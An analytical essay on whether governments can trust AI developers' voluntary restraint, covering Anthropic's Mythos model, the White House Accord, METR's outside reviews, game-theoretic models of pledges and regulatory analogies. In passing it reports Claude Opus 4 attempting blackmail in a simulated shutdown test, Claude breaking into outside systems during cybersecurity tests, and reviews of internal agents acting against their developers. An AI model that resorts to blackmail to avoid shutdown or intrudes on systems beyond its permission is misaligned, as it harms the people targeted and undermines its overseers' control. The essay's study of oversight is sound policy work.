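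Anthropic issues many warnings, and checking them against later events is a sensible way to judge the company. But the blackmail study was a stress test. Wilcox (2026), in an opinion piece hostile to Anthropic, describes it as "an extreme simulated shutdown test" in which Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of runs. An AI that misbehaves in a contrived situation may rarely or never meet that situation in ordinary use, so the absence of real cases doesn't refute the test, though it is evidence against forecasts of a wave of AI blackmail.

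Sacks argued that Anthropic had a habit of marketing through fear, but he accepted its warning about Mythos. He said he would give the company credit and that this warning was "more on the real side". He reasoned that as models get better at writing code, they also get better at finding bugs, so it made sense to give software companies a few months to patch theirs. He added that he was not calling Anthropic's earlier warnings insincere.

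He became less generous in the following weeks, when, according to the newsletter Hyperdimensional, he played down the model's capabilities and suggested that Anthropic had a "boy who cried wolf" problem. He then argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as capable and praised OpenAI for making it broadly available, saying it "may be the first cyber model that defenders actually get to use". His point about defenders is a real objection to restraint, since a withheld model can't help most of the people who need to defend themselves. A careful developer might release a model for that reason, so officials shouldn't always take a release as a sign of carelessness.

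Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, wrote two posts about Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, the second harsher than the first. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, he credited the company with "admirable restraint" but doubted that the model was as bad as it sounded. He quoted a friend's remark that nobody can disentangle real concern from fear-mongering used as marketing. In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, he wrote, "To a certain degree, I feel that we were played." He objected that Anthropic had tested the model with sandboxing, a barrier that normally contains an attack, turned off. He also thought that open models could already do a fair amount of the same work and that Mythos was only incrementally better than its recent predecessors.

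Marcus concluded that governments need to oversee releases, because the public is otherwise at the mercy of individual chief executives. Sacks distrusts the same warnings but opposes most of the rules that Marcus wants. A government that doubts a developer's motives therefore still needs other grounds for deciding whether to regulate.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on X on 9 April that "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion," according to NewsX. He was replying to AISLE, the security company whose founder had tested smaller models on one of Anthropic's showcased bugs. LeCun's charge differs from Palihapitiya's because a deluded company believes its own warnings, so it could be careful but have poor judgement. An official who agreed with LeCun could trust Anthropic's intentions and still ignore its account of the danger.

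Marcus reports that Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, also thought Mythos was probably less alarming than Anthropic claimed. The institute relays her wider criticism that Anthropic has marketed itself with a "veneer of safety" while concentrating on future catastrophes and neglecting ordinary present harms. People have used Claude in fraud schemes and in attempts to create malware. If she is right, a government could rely on Anthropic's safety reputation for only some kinds of danger.

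### What the numbers behind the warning show

The most useful criticism of the Mythos announcement came from people who checked Anthropic's figures. The company had advertised thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* points out that the 244-page system card uses the word "thousands" only once, about transcripts Anthropic reviewed for another purpose. The card's cybersecurity section contains no count of such vulnerabilities. The large number appeared only in the launch post and the Project Glasswing announcement.

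Anthropic later published more detail. Davi Ottenheimer, who writes flyingpenguin, broke down the update:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Findings that Mythos reported | 23,019 |
| Findings that Mythos estimated to be high or critical in severity | 6,202 |
| Findings that a person or security firm checked | 1,752 |
| Share of the checked findings that were real | 90.6% |

Ottenheimer objects that people read the first number in the table as a count of real bugs when it is the model's own ungraded output. He's right, but the table also supports Anthropic. Nearly 1,600 of the checked findings (90.6%) were real, which is a lot for one programme to find. Officials can't safely assume the same rate for the unchecked findings, because the checkers may have started with the most promising ones.

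Whether Mythos was a breakthrough depends partly on whether one measures the rise in successes or the fall in failures. In published results for CyberGym, a cybersecurity test, it scored 83.1%, against 66.6% for the earlier Opus 4.6. Successes therefore rose by a quarter, while failures fell by half, from 33.4% to 16.9%.

Anthropic did get publicity. Thomas Friedman interrupted his commentary on the war with Iran to devote a New York Times column to Mythos, according to Newport's sceptical essay *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*. PRmoment's *Communications lessons from Mythos on power, control and risk* observes that limited access can make a product seem more important and its maker more responsible. It adds that this also invites attention from regulators, and that any breach damages the credibility of a company that has built its story around control. Anthropic's credibility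 suffered in this way when outsiders got into Mythos.

Axios judged frightening messages effective for fundraising but "a scary pitch to consumers", and cited an NBC News poll in which only 26% of voters viewed AI positively. If the warnings cause some of that hostility, they harm the companies that issue them, which makes them better evidence of sincerity. Amodei denies that they are the main cause, and blames a decades-old distrust of companies, governments and the technology industry (quoted in Willison 2026). If he is right, his warnings harm him less than they seem to, which slightly strengthens his critics' case.

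### Rules that large firms can afford

A firm engages in regulatory capture when it shapes rules to serve itself rather than the public. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that in October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging startups. Clark, whose post had prompted the attack, called it "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

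Sacks explained the mechanism more clearly on 30 November 2026, in answer to Amodei's legislative proposals. Audits and evaluators "are fixed costs that big labs can absorb", he wrote, especially when a lab sells a single family of models. He thought they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. The column *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him in its account of that day, when OpenAI and Google DeepMind also called for limits.

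If complying with a law cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on compliance, while a startup with $40 million would spend half. The large company might gain more from the startup's disappearance than it spent on compliance, in which case it would want the law even if the law made nobody safer.

Sacks's objection is strong against a law that applies to every model. It is much weaker against a law that covers only developers of the most capable models, because the startup then bears no costs and the large company has burdened itself. However, such a law would leave out smaller models. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about these too, particularly those that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards.

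Anthropic's commercial interest is also easiest to see in the case of open models, because it sells access to closed models and free alternatives compete with them. In late 2025, LeCun accused Anthropic of acting on this interest, after the company reported a cyberattack that it said AI had carried out with almost no human oversight and a US senator called for tougher rules. According to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*, he thought such companies were using questionable studies to win rules that would disadvantage open models. Wilcox likewise argues that Anthropic depends on keeping its models "closed, proprietary, and expensive".

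In July 2026, Google and OpenAI joined dozens of others in signing a letter supporting open models, but Anthropic refused to sign. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes the company as alone in defending a business model on which all three depend. Amodei said that Anthropic had never called for a ban and that less capable open models were "a public good", but he still wanted tighter controls on what could make powerful models dangerous. If profits from closed models fully explained Anthropic's refusal, Google and OpenAI should have refused too. Anthropic could be more worried about the danger, or it could have more to lose because it has fewer other businesses.

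Sacks also argued that a developer doesn't need Washington's permission to slow down, as Bolt (2026) reports in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*. Amodei answers that only a law can ensure that everyone complies. A sincere developer could well prefer to stop only if its rivals also stop, but a developer with no intention of stopping could claim the same preference, so officials learn little from the claim.

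Some supporters of regulation share this suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for thinking that no regulation is needed, but also warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Sacks would presumably oppose strict licensing even if he thought Anthropic was sincere, because he also objects to it on competitive grounds. He told Fox Business that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China and could lose the race if it created an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines (Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*).

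### Holding back to keep the law away

A company can also restrain itself to avoid regulation altogether. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett modelled this for corporate pollution in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In their model, firms first choose how much to clean up voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to spend time and money organising to press for regulation. Firms can prevent the campaign by cleaning up just enough that consumers no longer find it worthwhile. The economists found that American firms reduced their toxic releases when the threat of regulation, measured by membership of conservation groups, was greater.

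Suppose a law on AI testing would be worth 100 to the public and the campaign to pass it would cost 40, leaving a net gain of 60. If developers voluntarily offer protection worth slightly more than 60, the public will accept it and not campaign, and the developers will avoid the rest of what the law would have required. If campaigning cost only 10, the developers would have to offer slightly more than 90.

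The public gets real protection in this example, and is no worse off than if it had fought. But the amount of restraint depends on the threat of a law, which careful firms and opportunists both respond to. This suggests that opportunists will stop holding back once they no longer expect legislation.

Brad Gerstner, an Anthropic investor and a guest on the April podcast, used Mythos in this way. He said that Anthropic deserved a ton of credit and "didn't need government to hold their hand", and he took its restraint as proof that one can trust the industry and market forces, in coordination with the government, without top-down regulation. But Anthropic was asking for regulation, so his argument is better evidence of how others can use its restraint than of why it held back. Avoiding regulation looks like a more plausible motive for the voluntary accord that the leading developers signed at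 the White House in September 2026, promising to police themselves, although the administration had little interest in a law anyway.

Critics risk arguing that a developer can never do anything right. If it asks for a law, they call this capture, and if it restrains itself without asking for one, they say it is trying to forestall a law. These accusations can't both be fair by default when made against a particular company. But an official judging how much to learn from an act of restraint can reasonably consider both motives, since either could lead an opportunist to hold back.

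### How rewards weaken the signal

In the earlier calculation, careful firms held back a dangerous model 90% of the time and opportunists 30% of the time, so one act of restraint raised the government's belief that a firm was careful from 0.5 to 0.75. If publicity makes opportunists hold back 70% of the time, one act raises that belief only to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.35) = 0.56. Even if each act were independent evidence, a firm would need five of them to raise the belief above 0.75.

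Nobody has measured how much of developers' restraint is motivated by publicity or a bid for favourable rules. OpenAI made GPT-5.5 broadly available when it could have withheld it, as Anthropic did with its own model, which is some evidence that withholding a model isn't always the more profitable choice. But the second company to declare its model too dangerous might expect less press coverage than the first, which could also explain OpenAI's decision.

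Rewards from the government have the same effect as publicity. In the version where a developer lost 100 by holding back, opportunists also held back when being believed was worth 120 instead of 60, so the government learned nothing from a developer's restraint.

That assumes officials give the full 120 to any firm that holds back. They could instead scale the reward to how likely they think the firm is to be careful. If every opportunist held back, officials would still put that probability at 0.5 and the reward would be only 60, so opportunists would stop holding back. If none did, restraint would prove that a firm was careful and earn the full 120, so opportunists would start again. Assuming that careful firms always hold back, the system balances when opportunists hold back one time in five. Restraint then raises the probability to 0.83, and the reward of 100 equals what an opportunist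 gives up by holding back.

If full belief were worth 150, opportunists would hold back half the time, and the government's belief that a developer is sincere would rise only to 0.67. At 200, every opportunist would hold back, and that belief would stay at 0.5. So the more governments reward restraint, the less they learn from it, even when they adjust the reward sensibly. But they also get more restraint, which may be worth having even if they can't tell who is sincere.

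### Self-serving and true

A company can profit from an accurate warning. A locksmith who says the locks on a street are easy to pick may want to sell new ones, but the neighbours should still test their locks.

UK AISI, which unlike Anthropic had nothing to sell, tested Mythos Preview and published results in April and May 2026. It found the model a step up on earlier ones. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, also treated the danger as real, and told Nolan (2026) that models like Mythos showed why international institutions urgently need to work together. These judgements count heavily against the claim that the danger was just publicity. They are weaker evidence of how much damage the model would do outside a test, where defenders may notice an attack and respond.

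The tests can't show why Anthropic held the model back. UK AISI would have received the same model and got the same results whether the company feared the consequences or wanted attention. A confirmed danger may even make the publicity more valuable, because customers now have a government's word that the product is powerful.

The results should still change an official's estimate somewhat. The estimate that an opportunist would hold back 70% of the time rested partly on the suspicion that the model was ordinary and the sacrifice small. If the model is powerful, Anthropic probably gave up more sales by withholding it. If an official lowered the figure to 50% for that reason, one act of restraint would raise her belief that the company is careful from 0.5 to 0.64. To return to the original 0.75, she would need reason to think that the publicity and the hope of favourable rules hadn't mattered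 either.

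## The view that only outside checks and enforcement make restraint credible

Many people think government officials shouldn't have to judge whether an AI developer is trustworthy, because even a developer that sincerely wants to hold back can't prove that it is doing so or guarantee that it will continue. People who hold this view would rather have an outside body inspect the developer and penalise it if it breaks its word.

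### Why sincerity is not enough

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anyone can test the biology filters on the public versions of Claude, but nobody outside Anthropic could have tested what its contractors were using, so public testing would have missed this.

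Anthropic volunteered that information, which counts in its favour. But a government can't tell how many lapses a developer has kept quiet about or failed to notice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company missed a case when it searched its records for times Claude had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It found the case only while assembling transcripts to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

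Officials can read a firm's published promise, but the firm can usually change it. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Anthropic can change the policy's contents at any time, so "the central principle is trust". He reads the policy as a plan of action, not a set of commitments. A government that relies on it is trusting whoever runs Anthropic at the time to follow it when doing so requires a sacrifice.

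A developer also has to give up more to keep its promise as rivals catch up, a collective action problem that an article in Lawfare treats as central to AI risk. In the earlier example, holding back was worth 140 to a careful developer. Suppose it promised to hold back when that meant giving up 100, but two rivals are now about to overtake it and the figure has risen to 150. It will break the promise, because 150 is more than holding back is worth to it. An official who was certain that the developer was careful, but saw a 40% chance of such a rise, could put the chance of it keeping its word at only 60%.

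The firm in this example made its promise honestly, but it couldn't guarantee what it would do later, when it would face different competitors and perhaps answer to different shareholders.

A large enough fine can deter an opportunistic developer from secretly breaking its promise. Suppose breaking the promise would save the developer 100, and officials' belief that it will keep the promise is worth 60 to it. With no fine, the developer would break the promise even if it were certain to be caught, because it would lose only 60. If officials always catch violations, a fine of just over 40 is enough to deter it. If they catch half, the fine has to exceed 140, and if they catch a quarter, 340.

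If the expected penalty for a violation is larger than what the firm saves by committing it, officials don't need to know whether the firm is careful or opportunistic. This requires both a fine and a decent chance of catching violations, and voluntary commitments usually provide neither.

### Who wants outside checks

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission who writes for the Brookings Institution, makes the broadest version of the argument. "Power does not regulate itself," he wrote in a critique of the Trump administration's AI framework. He cares most about whether democratic institutions or the companies that wield AI's power write the rules for it. A longer record of good behavior would not satisfy him, because the company would still make the decisions. He made a similar case in September 2026 in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*.

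The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) wants the law to require audits of all frontier developers. Nat Purser, its director of US policy, said in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that it is getting harder to understand why they do what they do. If she is right, a developer's good record with its older models is a poor guide to how well it will manage the next one.

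In September, New York legislators, joined by colleagues from California and Illinois, asked for verifiable pacing. Under their proposal, developers would negotiate a shared pace of development with policymakers, and independent third parties would verify that they kept to it. The proposal also includes a standard for reporting incidents in which models misbehave, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Regulation Push Demands Verified Development Pacing*. Mills notes that the states currently lack the authority to impose this.

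In Congress, Senator Elizabeth Warren used the chipmaker Nvidia as her example of why technology billionaires can't reliably police themselves. That example came from a national security dispute, so it is weak evidence about whether AI developers keep their safety promises. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission, offers a closer comparison in *Slippery slop*. She recalls that Meta began a series of self-governance initiatives around 2018, which in her view seemed intended to forestall government scrutiny. Jury trials later revealed that the company was concealing evidence that its products seriously harmed children and teenagers. Khan wants mandatory testing and independent supervision of AI developers, and she thinks prosecutors should use existing liability, consumer protection and criminal law against them now.

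Distrust of the companies doesn't always lead people to support outside checks. Three days after Amodei called for the industry to slow down, Olson (2026) reported in the Axios article *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that a lack of trust made swift oversight unlikely. The investor Gavin Baker told his followers that Amodei was surely sincere, but that the proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term". Baker didn't want "a few humans in control of intelligence", however well they meant. Others Olson describes feared that a slowdown would lock in the leading companies' advantage, or distrusted the safety groups that would do the checking.

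### Checks that developers have offered

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei accepted part of the case against relying on a company's word. He asked the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. One of his main reasons was AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. As Ramos summarises the proposals in *What Amodei's call for an AI pause gets wrong*, companies would admit embedded evaluators, the industry would set common safety standards through a new organisation, and democratic countries would cooperate internationally while also including China. A company can adopt only the first proposal by itself, and Anthropic promised to do so.

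Rubio-Licht (2026) writes in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that an embedded evaluator would verify that the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. This check is the best suited to finding hidden conduct, because someone who reads internal messages every day might notice that contractors were working without filters, or that managers had gone ahead with a training run despite a warning. If the evaluator were free to tell the government, it could learn of such conduct months before it appeared in a published report.

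Ramos asks who would select the evaluators. If the company can choose and dismiss them, the evaluators have a reason to be lenient. One answer comes from the nuclear industry, where companies set up an institute after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident through which their experts inspect each other's plants. *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), by a member of that institute's advisory board, recommends a similar system for AI but concedes that few companies will want to lend out key staff or risk leaking intellectual property.

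OpenAI made the same promise as Anthropic and has since backed a bill that would make embedded evaluators compulsory, but both companies have been slower to grant the full access they promised. METR spent about 11 weeks that autumn examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. But Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said this work had begun well before the promise and was separate from it, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

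An external audit is more limited, because it compares a company's claims with the evidence at one time and against one standard. If auditors used the same standard for every developer, officials could compare Anthropic with OpenAI or Meta without relying on any company's description of itself. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She listed measurement standards, channels for reporting failed checks, a duty to fix what the testers find, and clearly assigned responsibilities.

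Most of these measures were still proposals in the second half of 2026. Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, described Google's proposal for an independent, industry-backed organisation that would set standards and verify voluntary audits under federal oversight. In September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body to test models before release, and Musk proposed that rivals test each other's models.

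Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already taken part in a trial of something similar for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. xAI did not take part. The four companies let METR assess the risk that AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. METR tested internal models, with access to their written reasoning, and gave each company a private report. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR published but had no editorial control, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

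Outside review of a risk report is a relatively light burden on a developer, which writes its own assessment and has somebody else judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion. METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports at least five times since October 2025, so this check has gone further in practice than the others. It remains voluntary, and in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised only to "work towards" comprehensive public reviews. As thezvi noted, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, had the authority to request an outside review of the August report but had not done so when the report came out.

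A report is more useful to reviewers and officials if the company writes it as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) comes close in its section on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. The section makes eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, so an official who doubts the conclusion can look for the weakest claim. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which is hard to count as an outside check. Anthropic still decides whether the overall argument is good enough.

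### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. The companies agreed to have internal and external auditors assess the safety of their work. The Associated Press reported at the time that the accord also covers internal controls and a board committee, and that Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. The accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding".

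In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A developer could hire an auditor to examine only its password policy and truthfully say that it had an external auditor. In the earlier calculation, the fine would be zero and the firm would influence its own chance of being caught.

All six companies signed, so a signature doesn't help officials tell careful developers from opportunistic ones, but the companies' later choices might. A company that gave its auditor access to unreleased models and let the auditor publish the results would give up more than one that commissioned a short private review.

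According to AP, it was still unclear by early December how much oversight the companies would accept. Congress had several bills and discussion drafts, some bipartisan, but had not agreed on what a final law should contain. The accord allowed for future regulation, but Trump continued to encourage the industry to police itself.

That also weakens the accord, because voluntary restraint depends partly on the threat of a law, as in the earlier model of corporate pollution. The Los Angeles Times contributor suspects that AI's biggest problem may be that the US government can no longer make such a threat believable.

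### A race with pledges and penalties

The accord is a pledge with no penalty for breaking it. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models developers who can choose whether to pledge but face a penalty if they pledge and then break their word.

In their model, two teams race to build a dominant AI system. A team can take safety precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skip them. The winner takes a large prize, which the teams share if they finish together. A team that skips precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained.

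Suppose that a reckless team moves 1.5 times as fast as a careful one and has a 50% chance of disaster. If the prize is worth 100 per round of a careful team's race, and one ignores the much smaller sums that teams earn along the way, a team can expect roughly the following per round:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is reckless |
|---|---|---|
| Team is careful | 50 | 0 |
| Team is reckless | 75 | 37.5 |

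A team earns more by being reckless, whatever its rival does. But if both are reckless, they get 37.5 each, compared with 50 each if neither were.

With this speed advantage, the conflict arises when the chance of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. Below that range, two reckless teams do better than two careful ones, because the time they save outweighs the danger to them. Above it, disaster is so likely that teams learn to be careful without any rules. Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 teams that tended to copy the strategies that earned the most.

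Han and colleagues first considered a blanket penalty that slows down any reckless team. If the penalty is severe and easy to impose, it makes teams careful in the middle range of danger, but also when the danger is low, where they count the lost innovation as over-regulation. A regulator could avoid this by penalising recklessness only when the danger is high enough, but regulators often don't know how dangerous a new technology is until people are already using it.

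Pledges avoid some of this difficulty. Before the race, each team can offer to be careful, and the agreement takes effect only if both do. If a team then breaks it, either its rival or an outside institution slows it down. A team that refuses to pledge faces no penalty.

When the danger is low, teams that openly refuse to pledge do best, so innovation continues. In the lower part of the middle range of danger, the most successful teams pledge, keep their word and punish teams that break theirs. They are careful towards teams that have pledged and reckless towards those that refuse, so a team gains no head start by refusing, and it is punished if it pledges and cheats. At higher levels of danger, teams are careful even without a pledge.

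None of these teams cares about safety for its own sake. They are all opportunists, in the terms used earlier, but the penalty gets them to keep their promises. This is the best theoretical support for the view that enforcement can replace reputation. It also gives reason for caution about the White House Accord, because teams that pledge and then cheat can survive in the model when punishment harms the punisher heavily relative to its effect.

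Two of the model's assumptions matter a lot for AI. The first is that teams and institutions can see who broke a pledge, which governments find difficult. The second is that only the teams' own gains and losses count, so in a disaster the reckless team loses its winnings but nobody else is harmed. If an accident could injure the public, recklessness would be worth allowing in fewer cases, possibly none, and blanket penalties would compare much better with voluntary pledges.

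### What the checkers need from the developer

Han and colleagues suggest that damaging a cheater's public reputation could be an effective punishment. Defenders of reputation also have an objection that is harder to answer, that outside checks depend on the developer's cooperation. Tech Policy Press notes that outside auditing requires data and computing power that private companies largely control, and that CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements. In the earlier example, if the developer hid enough evidence to cut the chance of detection from a half to a quarter, the fine needed to deter it would rise from 140 to 340.

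Anthropic supplied a lot of information for METR's early reviews of the company. For the October 2025 review, METR received the unredacted report, other internal materials, written answers and interviews with key employees. In March 2026, according to METR (2026), Anthropic provided five passages missing from the public version of another report and answered more than two dozen questions. This access was useful, but an official reading the reviews still has to assume, partly from a judgement about Anthropic's character, that the company didn't hold back documents that would have changed METR's mind.

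She also has to trust METR. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but the companies give it access and free use of their models. Olson reports that industry sceptics point to a long list of financial and personal ties between METR and Anthropic. Someone who distrusts both organisations has little reason to be reassured when they agree.

METR's review of the misalignment section in the August 2026 report is a fairly good test of the reply. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. METR made small changes after receiving the company's comments but kept all its conclusions. According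 to thezvi's summary, METR questioned the report's methodology but agreed that the risk was low.

Anthropic let METR, an outside reviewer, criticise its reasoning in public when it could have prevented this, which is some evidence of good faith. The criticism also makes it harder to dismiss METR as a mouthpiece for the company. METR agreed that the risk was low, but this does little to verify the underlying facts, because METR got them from Anthropic. If Anthropic had left out a serious incident, the review would probably have missed it.

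An earlier review, from May 2026, depended less on Anthropic's account. METR (2026) examined the company's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. It found that a staff survey was too small to show much and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of the model and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. An official could therefore believe the claim without relying much on Anthropic's word or argument.

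A November review with more access was less favourable to Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the August report and extensive internal data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public report had described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall, which readers could not have discovered from that report alone.

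The public can't check METR's conclusion either. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. His second reason is serious, because publishing the evidence might increase the danger METR was trying to measure.

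A government inspector could avoid this problem. If the law gave her access and required her to keep trade secrets confidential, she could read the evidence without revealing it to competitors. She could also order changes, which METR had no power to do. The developer's cooperation would matter less, because the developer could no longer decide which documents to show her.

A developer's safety reputation would still matter to some extent under outside enforcement, since inspectors can't read everything and staff can follow the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he resigned, argued that people need to look beyond particular rules and laws to the companies' culture. thezvi agrees in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that culture is essential, because a company determined to game a rule will find a way.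 A regulator with legal powers but few inspectors would want to know which developers were most likely to game its rules.

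## Whether regulators in other industries reward a good record

For decades, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has overseen far more factories than it can visit often, so it has to decide which ones to leave alone. With so many factories, researchers can measure whether good behaviour affects that decision, and whether the factories that inspectors trusted deserved that trust. Other researchers have studied bribery fines, jury trials and the chemical industry's attempt to police itself. In aviation, two crashes led to public inquiries into how far a regulator had relied on a manufacturer.

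### Fewer inspections

The EPA encourages companies to look for their own violations and report them in return for lower penalties. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that regulators took a voluntary report as a sign that a firm was policing itself well, and moved enforcement resources away from firms that had made one. The firms that reported violations and promised to police themselves then improved their compliance and environmental performance, so the reduced scrutiny seems to have been deserved.

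Some self-policing factories deserved reduced scrutiny more than others. In a 2008 draft, Toffel and Short reported that factories which committed to self-policing had fewer abnormal events causing toxic pollution on average. They found strong evidence of this improvement among factories with clean compliance records, but none among those with more problematic records. Regulators seem to have made a similar distinction. Another draft, *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up*, reports that they reduced their scrutiny most for factories with strong compliance records.

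This is the best evidence here that a good record can both earn and justify a government's trust. It also suggests that a confession is a less reliable sign of care when it comes from a factory with a bad history, because an opportunistic manager there has more to gain from fewer inspections and so more reason to imitate a careful one.

The main threat to the study is that factories chose whether to report their violations. A factory that had just hired a good environmental manager might have started reporting violations and polluting less at the same time, even if the programme had no effect on it. That would matter a lot to someone deciding whether to create such a programme, but less to an inspector, who only needs to know that factories which report themselves tend to behave well afterwards. Measurement is a bigger problem for the inspector, because fewer visits lead to fewer recorded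 violations even if factories behave no better. Counting pollution events instead partly avoids this problem.

Companies also choose which violations to disclose. Over 90% of the violations they disclosed under the EPA's policy concerned reporting and record-keeping, and some companies may have admitted small violations to distract inspectors from larger ones. Companies were more likely to disclose violations if inspectors had visited them recently or the government had prosecuted them. If an agency stopped inspecting companies because they disclosed violations, it would therefore remove one of their main reasons to do so.

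### Smaller fines

A good reputation can also help a firm that the government has already caught breaking the law. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 bars American companies from bribing foreign officials. Companies settle almost all cases under the act by negotiating with the Justice Department, and often with the Securities and Exchange Commission too. In *Crime, Punishment and the Value of Corporate Social Responsibility*, Hong, Kubik and colleagues (2019) studied 131 of these cases against publicly traded American firms between 1989 and 2016.

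They measured social responsibility with scores from the research firm KLD, which graded companies on about 60 indicators in areas such as charity, employee relations and the environment. They compared each company's score with others in its industry. They also divided each fine by the revenue the company gained from bribery, so that a small fine for a small crime wouldn't look like leniency.

A firm whose score was one standard deviation higher paid about 30% less, or $6.6 million off the average fine of $22 million. But responsible firms might have committed milder offences in ways the revenue figures missed. To isolate differences in scores that were unrelated to the bribery, Hong and colleagues used the length of the legal code in each firm's home state, adjusted for population. Firms in states with longer codes tend to have higher scores, but those laws shouldn't much affect what a subsidiary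 does in China or Iraq. The estimated discount using this method was 65%, or $14.3 million.

Those percentages are somewhat too high. The 65% comes from a coefficient of −0.65 in a model whose outcome is the logarithm of the fine relative to bribery revenue, which corresponds to a reduction of 1 − e^(−0.65), or about 48%. The same correction turns 30% into 26%, so the discounts for a good record on matters other than bribery are still large.

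I would trust the direction of the larger estimate more than its size. States with long legal codes also have higher earnings, pay their judges more, and are less likely to be in the South. The effect remained when Hong and colleagues allowed for these differences, but the estimate became less precise. Their scores also stop in 2009, so they matched a firm that settled in 2016 with a score seven years old. For 48 of the 131 cases, they lacked data on the revenue from bribery and had to estimate it.

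The study also can't show what prosecutors believed. Hong and colleagues model the negotiation as two parties splitting the difference between what each expects if talks fail. Suppose the government expects to collect $12 million in court after legal costs, and the firm expects to lose $18 million. They settle at $15 million. If jurors would go easier on an admired company, the government might expect only $8 million and the firm might expect to lose $14 million. They would then settle at $11 million, even if the prosecutor thought the company's good works were a sham. Prosecutors may also have given admired firms the benefit of the doubt themselves, but the fines would look the same either way.

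The firms also did not clearly earn their discount. Companies in the sample with higher scores had not made noticeably less from bribery and were no more likely to report it voluntarily. The EPA's inspectors were responding to conduct in the area they regulated, whereas the KLD scores mostly covered things other than bribery. An official who trusted an AI developer's security because of its gifts to charity would likewise be judging conduct in one area by conduct in another.

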